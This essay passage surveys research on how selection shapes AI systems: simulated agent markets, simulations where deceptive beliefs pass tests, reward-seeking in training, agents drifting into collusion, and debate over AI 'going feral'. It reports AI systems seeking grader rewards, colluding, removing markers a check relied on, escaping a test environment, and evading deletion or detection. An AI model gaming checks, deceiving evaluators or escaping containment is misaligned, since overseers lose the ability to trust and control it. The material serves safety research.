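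### A market whose rules no agent knew

In each round, 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts received the same arithmetic problem, such as 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936. They had no calculator, so they had to write out any working.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues then ran two markets with different charges:

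- The *accuracy market* fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money.
- The *token market* had no fines but charged one unit per output token, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, a program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude wrote a changed version of that agent's prompt. In a third, neutral version, the program randomly removed two agents each round and randomly chose a parent for each replacement.

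The agents were never told the payment rule, their balances or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not told these things either, so nothing in the market could deliberately exploit the rules.

The team ran each version ten times for 25 rounds, with these average results:

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral version |
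|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founders (of 20) with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents descended from the most successful founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The prompts changed as expected. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", and one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

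Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral version, which had no selection. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but if it reflects a real bias towards more elaborate prompts, that bias could account for about half of the 57-point gain in the accuracy market. Selection probably explains the rest, since the accuracy market finished significantly above the neutral version. The token market is stronger evidence of selection because accuracy fell there, while any such bias would have raised it.

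### Why accuracy collapsed when only tokens had a price

Wrong answers were not penalised in the token market, so selection did not act directly on accuracy. Accuracy fell because accuracy and token use are *correlated traits*, which share a cause and so tend to change together. For example, a model that writes out a long multiplication step by step uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the experiment. It was almost as high in the neutral version (0.78), so selection did not create it.

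Suppose one agent writes 100 tokens and is right 10% of the time, while another writes 400 and is right 80% of the time. If the second goes bankrupt and a copy of the first replaces it, average token use falls from 250 to 100, and average accuracy falls from 45% to 10%. In the Price equation, the selection term for accuracy is negative even though accuracy had no effect on which agent survived.

Selection also narrowed the population. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. The two versions replaced agents at almost the same rate, about two per round, so faster turnover cannot explain the difference. But only the five most profitable agents could be parents in the token market, whereas any agent could be a parent in the neutral version.

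Pilgrim and colleagues compare the useless agents that needed few resources to the selfish AI systems that the researcher Dan Hendrycks expects selection to favour, though no agent here was pursuing its own interest. Tierra's parasites also spread because they took fewer resources to copy.

The researchers built much of this outcome into the experiment. They chose the task because they knew that writing out the working improves a model's arithmetic. They also wrote the payment and replacement rules, and describe the design as close to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. The agents did not trade, negotiate or set prices, and no customer could stop buying from an agent that was usually wrong. Agents with a calculator might have become cheaper and more accurate. The experiment used one model for everything, and the team had already used a pilot to adjust the population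 size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts.

Ordinary rewriting by a language model supplied enough heritable variation for selection to reshape a population in 25 rounds, a result that was observed rather than built in. The result is most relevant to work that people pay for but rarely check.

### Beliefs that pass the test

Many developers do check their models, but a test can itself become the thing that selection favours. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explored this with a purely mathematical population. No language model took part. Each simulated "model" is a fixed number of beliefs, and each belief has two values:

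- its *alignment signal*, which is how much it raises or lowers the model's test score
- its *true value*, which is how much good or harm it does in the world

A belief is "deceptive" if it has a positive signal but a negative true value, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. For example, a habit of telling people what they want to hear might please evaluators and still do harm.

In each generation, the program tests every model on a set of questions. Each question activates some of the model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of those beliefs. The program then picks parents at random, and each model's chance of being picked is proportional to e<sup>*βF*</sup>, where *F* is its score and *β* is the strength of selection. At *β* = 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be picked. Each child either inherits all of a parent's beliefs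 or has a few replaced with others from a common pool.

How many deceptive beliefs there are at the start depends on the correlation *ρ* between signal and true value:

starting share = 1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*) / 2π

The share of beliefs that are deceptive, meaning they have positive signals but are harmful, starts at 25% when signal and true value are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), about 10% when *ρ* = 0.8, and zero when the test measures true value perfectly. Selection removes beliefs with negative signals, whatever their true value. When *ρ* = 0, half of the beliefs with positive signals are harmful, so the deceptive share rises as beliefs with negative signals disappear. It reached about 35% on average in Eicher's simulations.

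Final test scores averaged between 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of *ρ*, but average true value rose from about zero when *ρ* = 0 to 0.40 when *ρ* = 1. A developer who saw only the scores could not have told a harmless population from one in which a third of the beliefs were deceptive.

Mutation widened this gap. In a version with separate clusters of good, neutral and deceptive beliefs, mutation raised the average score under strong selection from 0.70 to 0.96. True value stayed slightly negative, and was a little lower under strong than under weak selection.

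In the clustered version, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive when the deceptive cluster supplied only 10% of the available beliefs. The 32% probably overstates that cluster's share of the final beliefs. It counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value, which probably includes many from the neutral cluster, whose average true value was barely above zero.

Eicher also tried to improve the tests. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value on its own. Gradually making the signal track true value more closely cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while scores stayed about the same. The paper's conclusion lists higher scores among the benefits, but its results do not support this.

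Harmful beliefs can persist in the simulation by assumption, because selection depends only on the score. The simulation's result is how many persist under different tests. These numbers cannot be applied to real models, because nobody knows the value of *ρ* for a real safety test or whether a model's beliefs can be separated in this way.

### Traits that spread during training

This kind of selection can also occur while a single model is training. The model does not reproduce, but in reinforcement learning its possible answers behave like competing types in a population, and those that earn high rewards become more common.

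*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to a small artificial example of such training. Every answer has a fixed trait score, for instance 1 if its tone is confident and 0 if it is not. Since training changes only how often each answer appears, the transmission term is zero, leaving:

change in average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is an answer's trait score, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a confident answer (*s* = 1) or a hesitant one (*s* = 0), and the confident answer is correct more often. If training for correctness raises the confident answer's probability to 60%, *ω* is 1.2 for the confident answer and 0.8 for the hesitant one. The covariance of *ω* and *s* is (0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0) − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of confident answers rises by 10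 percentage points even though nobody rewarded confidence.

In the paper's example, the rewards stay the same while the traits attached to the answers vary, so reward rises identically in every version but the trait develops differently. As with Eicher's test scores, a developer cannot tell from the reward alone which other traits are spreading. The equation fits the example exactly because it is an identity, so the fit doesn't show why traits spread in large models.

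Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to measure these pressures in real training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and report that it held up in several reinforcement-learning setups. The measurements are meant to help developers identify which pressure makes a harmful trait more common, so they can change that pressure instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

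One particularly concerning trait is *reward-seeking*, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will reward instead of doing the task for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simple mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes this more likely. A plausible reason is that a trick for one kind of programming problem earns rewards only on those problems, while guessing what the grader will reward can help on every kind. In the post's model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, if the training is varied enough.

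The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run. They trained each version on invented documents in which its grader wanted one thing and someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not produce reward-seeking in every model.

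### Agents that drift after training

Agents can also change after training without leaving offspring. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents a growing record of their past choices and rewards. The weights stayed the same, so only the text in the prompt could change the agents' behaviour.

In the first experiment, an agent could solve a maths problem directly at a cost of 0.2 units or use a coding tool for 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on easy problems and 5 on hard ones. On a hard problem, the tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. In each round the agents worked through easy problems, where the tool was seldom needed, and then Han and colleagues tested them on hard ones:

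| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The two trained versions started with higher accuracy than the original Qwen model but ended slightly below it. That final gap means little, because one trained version scored 43.3% after two rounds and 52.2% after three. "Alignment" in this experiment also meant only a habit of using a tool, which is very different from honesty or obedience.

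In the second experiment, eight agents could see one another's choices. In each round, an agent could collude or refuse. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that refused kept what they had. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion initially cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with the other. But early success encouraged more agents to collude. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often nearly disappeared.

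So the same trained model could become more or less compliant depending on a rule the researchers chose. In a third experiment, on group bargaining, the trained model kept to its assigned role throughout, while the untrained one increasingly departed from its own. Together, the experiments show that experience can override training, but they don't show that it usually does.

Since the agents had no offspring, this was learning rather than natural selection. Clearing the record would presumably undo most of the change. The change would become heritable if an agent passed its record to the agents it started, as some of the systems described earlier do with notes and saved skills.

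### Could selection favour helping people?

In the accuracy market, selection favoured a trait that would help customers, but only because the researchers had fined wrong answers. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that benefit people even though helping takes resources away from reproduction. In their model, the individual that reproduces is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. A lineage is all the individuals with the same inherited policy, such as a family of models, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment.

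An *aligned* instance spends a share *c* of its resources on serving people, while a *self-directed* one spends everything on making more instances. Helping people in general does not give an aligned lineage an advantage, because a larger or richer human population can support all lineages, including those that contributed nothing.

The advantage comes from failures. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all. If people then restore mainly the instances that were helpful, alignment works like insurance. In the simplest case, people always identify the helpful instances and the AI systems cannot repair themselves. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of cycles and a share *f* of the lineage is aligned, the lineage's long-run growth is:

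(1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *cf*)] + *p* ln(*hf*)

Here *m* is the number of successors a self-directed instance funds in a normal cycle, and *h* is the number a restored instance leaves after a failure. Growth is highest when the aligned fraction of the lineage is *f* = *p* / *c*, where *p* is the probability of failure per cycle and *c* is the share of resources that alignment uses. If failures occur in 5% of cycles and alignment uses 10% of resources, selection favours a lineage in which half of the instances are aligned. The mixture is a hedge, like a plant producing some seeds that sprout early and others that sprout late.

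*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same selection model to an agent that has to choose between its task and another objective. Copies whose action goes unrewarded are discarded. If users reward the task action 80% of the time, selection in the model favours a lineage that takes it 80% of the time. If the environment rewarded only the task, the other objective would disappear.

In Lo and Zhao's full model, two things reduce the aligned share. People sometimes restore the wrong instances, and AI systems may be able to repair themselves:

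*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

Here *s* is the chance that people restore an aligned instance, 1 − *s* is the chance that they restore a self-directed one, and *a* is the AI systems' capacity to repair themselves as a fraction of people's capacity to restore them. If the result is negative, selection favours no alignment. With the same failure rate and cost as before, the formula gives:

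| Chance that people restore an aligned instance | AI self-repair, relative to human repair | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |

Alignment can therefore disappear well before AI systems are as good at repair as people. It can also disappear without any technical progress, because a growing AI population must share a limited amount of human help. People may also stop checking which systems were helpful, since checking takes effort and they benefit even when others do it.

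Even when some alignment lasts, it may be too little for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. Alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52% of one set of 1,000 simulations, which differed only in when failures occurred. But in this model, AI systems that cannot repair themselves at all cannot drive people to extinction, because their own numbers collapse as human help declines.

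Several of these outcomes follow directly from the model's assumptions that aligned activity helps people, that self-directed activity harms them, and that people can restore whichever systems they prefer. The insurance effect also requires instances of a lineage to act independently. Copies of one AI model may well make the same choice in the same situation, and the lineage could not then spread its risk. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

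They also consider what happens when people directly restrict the reproduction of systems they judge to be self-directed. Suppose these judgements are wrong 10% of the time, real alignment slows growth by 10%, and merely appearing aligned slows it by 15%. If the restriction cuts reproduction by 10%, self-directed systems still grow fastest. At 30%, aligned systems do. At 90%, systems that only appear aligned grow fastest, because they always escape the restriction, while truly aligned ones are sometimes restricted by mistake.

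If the penalties end and people no longer favour aligned systems, the gains erode. If alignment reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in each human one, a fully aligned lineage's size relative to a self-directed rival would fall to about 8% of its starting value within a single human generation. The model assumes that human control has ended and does not estimate how likely that is.

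## Do people still choose which variants persist?

Lo and Zhao's last calculation assumes people have lost control over which AI systems reproduce. Some researchers think competition between companies is already taking this control away. Others think people have domesticated AI systems, like dogs or wheat, and will keep them that way unless someone releases them.

### The argument from competition

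*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to build helpful ones.

Suppose two companies use similar agents to run their sales. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it earns more whenever doing so is profitable, and rivals copy whichever design earns more. Agents with weak constraints could therefore spread without anyone wanting a lawbreaking agent. Hendrycks expects oversight to weaken in a similar way. A company that has found no mistakes in an agent's work for a year stops checking it, because checking costs money.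 Eventually agents run the projects that develop new agents, and people lose influence over what the next generation is like.

"Selfish" here describes an agent's effects, not its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. By this definition, a system that helps engineers build a more capable but less understandable model has behaved selfishly, even if it did exactly what they asked. Such a broad definition makes selfish traits easy to find, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming, since a system can be selfish in this sense without seeking power or resisting shutdown.

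### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian space*, which places evolving populations according to properties they have to different degrees, such as how accurately their members copy themselves, or how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Paradigm cases of natural selection, in which many small changes build up complex adaptations, are at one extreme. Marginal cases meet Lewontin's conditions but lack some of the features that make such adaptations possible.

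Boudry and Friederich expect AI development to differ from the paradigm in several ways:

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Where traits come from | A few parents | Earlier models, rival companies and open-source projects |
| Direction | None | Engineers predict what a change will do and decide which versions to keep |

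They consider direction the most important of these, and think the choice of survivors matters more than the source of variation. If a breeder always keeps the calmest puppies, the dogs will become calmer even if the puppies vary at random.

In this account, *domestication* means that people control reproduction. People kill dogs that attack them, or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become docile as a result. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated population *goes feral* when it starts to reproduce without human control. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release.

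Their main objection to Hendrycks is that he changes his definition of natural selection partway through the argument. He uses a broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that selection acts on AI, but his prediction of selfishness holds only for blind selection. They agree with him that AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without supervision.

Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI weapons. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) shares Boudry and Friederich's view but adds a case in which the breeders intend no harm. Users favour chatbots that please them, and such chatbots have encouraged some people's delusions.

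Competition can also favour safety. Airlines compete on their safety records, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But passengers hear about plane crashes, whereas in the token market nobody penalised wrong answers and accuracy collapsed. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that advanced AI could fail in many more ways than a nuclear reactor, and that its makers understand it less well.

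### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

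These scenarios correspond closely to domestication and going feral. The April paper warns that AI research is moving from the first towards the second, through agents that rewrite, reward or deploy themselves. It also warns that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it is more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

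Boudry answered the paper point by point in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and *PNAS* published a condensed version as a letter in July. The biologists and Steels replied in the same journal. Both sides believe uncontrolled AI evolution would be dangerous, but Boudry thinks the paper overstates how close it is.

### Does breeding for ability erode control?

Farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour and milk production, which had no effect on the farmers' ability to control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because they have more of that ability. According to the April paper, breeding is therefore likely to weaken human control over AI, although it strengthened control over cattle.

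Boudry points to chess programs, which now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be. In Boudry's view, a drive for dominance or self-preservation does not come with ability. Someone would have to program it, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that a system can become very capable at one thing without seeking power, but a chess program can only choose moves. A coding agent learns to find faults in software and can use that skill to repair a program or get around a restriction. More capable agents may therefore also be harder to control, just as accuracy and token use were correlated in the simulated market.

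An agent can escape its limits without having a drive for dominance. A commenter on a later essay, Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, describes an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident suggests that capable agents can be hard to contain, but it isn't evidence that selection made them that way.

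### Many breeders or an ecology?

Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. The April paper compares the result to an ecology, because so many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. They can also undo one another's work. A company might select a model for docility, but then a platform might select versions that keep users engaged, and criminals might select versions that are good at attacks.

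Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way, with countless medieval farmers shaping their crops without a central plan. Dog owners wanted different things and produced very different breeds, so he argues that having AI breeders with different aims should make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. If a platform breeds an addictive chatbot, he attributes the harm to people pursuing profit, as with cigarettes.

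People still select among open-weight models, even though many users choose separately. Their choices prevent the models from becoming alike only if the users want different things. If most want a model that is cheap, quick and agreeable, their separate choices favour similar variants and can spread a trait that none of them had in mind. Darwin called something similar "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without planning to. Unconscious selection describes the use of open-weight models better than either deliberate breeding or an ecology without breeders.

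### Do benchmarks keep the Darwin Gödel Machine domesticated?

The April paper cites the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of research approaching the ecosystem scenario, because its agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry objects that researchers chose the coding tests, and that the scores largely determine which agents have offspring. Boudry compares the system to a corn breeder, and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic.

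By the April paper's definitions, Boudry is right, because people set the criteria and wrote the program that controls reproduction. But that program uses only a score, unlike a corn breeder, who looks at the corn. One of the system's agents raised its score by removing the markers that a check relied on. A human-set benchmark therefore keeps a lineage domesticated only with respect to what the benchmark measures.

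### Can testing catch rare failures?

Even people who choose carefully which AI variants persist might miss a dangerous trait. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by how they behave rather than how they work inside, and that behavioral tests can miss rare catastrophes.

Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but says that all breeders worked this way until recently. People bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. But the approach sometimes went wrong. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato breeders whose new varieties turned out to be poisonous.

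Suppose a model fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance (0.99999<sup>10,000</sup>) of seeing no failure. If a million people then give the model one task each, about ten will encounter the failure. A new model can reach millions of users within days, whereas a new potato variety spreads over years, which gives people time to notice a fault.

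Tests can also miss common behaviour if a system acts differently when tested. Müller and colleagues add that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry doubts that current models deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more offspring if the trick works, but a deployed language model isn't copied more often when it misleads someone. Boudry thinks models imitate deception because they learned from text by people who deceive. Developers also retrain models that act deceptively, so selection currently works against deception.

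Boudry's argument is a good reason to doubt that deception is building up through natural selection. But when a model misleads its developer, the developer has still lost control over what passes the test, whatever caused the deception. Retraining also removes only the deception that developers detect, much as selection in Eicher's simulation removed only the beliefs that scored badly on the test.

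### Does imperfect control select for evasion?

Antibiotics kill most bacteria, and the survivors tend to be those that resist the drug. According to the April paper, imperfect control over AI reproduction will likewise select most strongly for whatever helps a system escape. Boudry agrees that such selection would make feral AI systems hard to eliminate.

Suppose a security program finds and deletes 99% of ordinary copies of an agent but only 50% of copies with a trait that helps them hide. At first, one copy in 10,000 has the trait. If every survivor leaves the same number of offspring, the share with the trait rises to 0.5% after one round of deletions, 20% after two and 93% after three.

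But this population can still die out. Since half of the evasive copies disappear each round, each survivor must leave at least two offspring on average to keep their number from falling. If survivors average 1.5 offspring, the number of evasive copies falls by a quarter each round, even as they become nearly the whole population. Imperfect control can therefore eliminate a lineage if it does so before better forms of evasion appear. The process also requires heritable variation, which exact copying does not supply.

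### What do computer viruses show?

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing analogue to feral AI. Programmers have released viruses for decades, and some viruses change their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have kept up well enough to prevent a catastrophe. Boudry expects a similar arms race in which well-behaved AI systems hunt feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

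Computer viruses are a limited analogy because most of them do not evolve. They copy themselves, but programmers write most of the new versions, so Boudry and Friederich list them as a marginal case of natural selection. Decades of experience with viruses show that self-copying software can spread without causing a disaster, but they are little evidence about software that also produces useful heritable changes. Boudry's expectation also depends on defenders having AI systems that are capable and under control, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

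Feral animals offer another comparison. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that returned to the wild, domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive there, yet many have thrived anyway. A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into them. Feral AI systems would likewise start with traits people had selected, such as helpfulness, although selection could later remove them.

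### Three kinds of human choice

Much of this dispute concerns powers that people can have separately:

- *Choosing each variant:* A person examines every new version and decides whether to keep it.
- *Choosing the criterion:* People decide what counts as success, but a program or an agent applies the rule.
- *Being able to stop the process:* People can halt reproduction and shut down the existing copies.

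Ray did not score Tierra's programs or choose which ones survived, but he could always switch off the computer. Users of published open-weight models do choose which versions to keep, but nobody sets a common criterion for those choices or can withdraw every copy.

For the systems in earlier sections, the choices are divided as follows:

| Case | Who chooses each variant? | Who sets the criterion? | Who can stop the process? |
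|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent for a single task | The main agent | The user, through the task | The user |
| Saved subagents and skills | The main agent or the user | Often nobody explicitly; useful files last | The user, unless copies have spread |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A program | The researchers | The researchers |
| OurArk | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| Irregular's retrained model | The agent | Irregular, which set the goal | Irregular |
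| Models that agents train in PostTrainBench | The agent, which submits one | The researchers | The researchers |
| A large company's next model | The company's staff | The company's staff | The company, unless it publishes the weights |
| Copies that spread without supervision | Nobody | Nobody | Possibly nobody |

Agents already choose many individual variants. This has little evolutionary effect for ordinary subagents, because they leave no descendants. It matters more for saved subagents, because an agent that habitually reuses one kind of file could shape a whole library without anyone deciding it should.

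People mainly control the selection criterion for self-rewriting agents, so a poor test does more damage than it would if a person also inspected every version. People give up part of this control too in some systems, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose reviewer also evolves.

People at the large companies still have all three powers over successor models, but choosing each variant can become a formality. A manager who approves a model after reading an agent's summary of tests that other agents designed and ran makes the final decision with little independent basis for it. Agents still seem unable to take over the whole job, because they are poor at designing new tests.

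If AI systems took over all these choices, their evolution might not be blind. Boudry and Friederich think that sufficiently intelligent systems would plan it. *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, a forum post, objects that any code such a system introduced would itself be subject to selection. Both can be true, as in Lo and Zhao's model, where agents design their offspring but lineages that aim for the wrong behaviour still lose ground to better-adapted ones. Even if AI systems planned their own evolution, it would still be outside human control.

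### Central control of reproduction

The April paper's main remedy is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under central human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this control must be "absolute and complete". The paper also proposes treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing the selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. According to the NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), it recommends evolving AI only in isolation from the outside world and releasing the results after thorough testing. The NESS doubts that this is enough, because a deceptive system might behave well until its release.

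*Robot Evolution* had earlier proposed central control, with a kill switch, for robots that evolve physically. Such robots must be assembled from parts, so a factory is a natural place to intervene. Reproducing a model takes only a copied file and a suitable computer, and people around the world already have copies of open-weight models. A central authority could still restrict new models and large data centres, but this would give it great power over who may develop AI, and it could not recall every existing copy.

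Perfect control is also a standard that no authority is likely to meet. The example of the security program suggests a more realistic aim: keeping unsupervised copies from leaving more than one successor each, on average. Limiting access to powerful processors and cloud accounts would help even if some copies got around the limits.

The two sides also disagree about how much evidence governments should need before they act. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that this principle ignores the harm of forgoing a technology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although the disease itself caused far more clots. Yet Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents,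 so people can favour such a ban without agreeing on how soon AI might go feral. Central control of all AI reproduction would mean giving up much more, so it needs a stronger case.

### Testing whether a system can evolve

Regulators would need to know which systems to restrict. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

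1. The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions.
3. It has a way to produce variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
4. Something makes certain variants more successful, such as a benchmark, user engagement or the ability to avoid controls.
5. It can act on its environment, for example through a browser, a command line or cloud services.

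In Continual Harness, for example, an agent revises its own prompt, subagents, skills and memory during one continuous run. The assessment therefore has to cover the whole agent, not just its model. But an agent that only revises itself in place does not yet form a lineage.

The five properties are also common. AgentFactory arguably has all five, although a README helper poses little danger. A useful assessment would have to measure how much of each property a system has. One measure is how many successors a version leaves without human approval, and whether those successors can also reproduce.

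Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their proposed limits have no numbers. They would bar high-impact agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Irregular's agent would have broken the deployment rule when it put its retrained model into service. Developers would have to run these agents in isolation, log their risky actions independently and test whether they still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Each variant would also carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, though revocation would work only on computers that check signatures.

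Developers would also have to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and other parts that can pass to later versions. These records would show which versions descended from which and how many successors each had, though they would not stop a system from reproducing. Researchers could combine the records with measurements of a trait to apply the Price equation to systems in real use.
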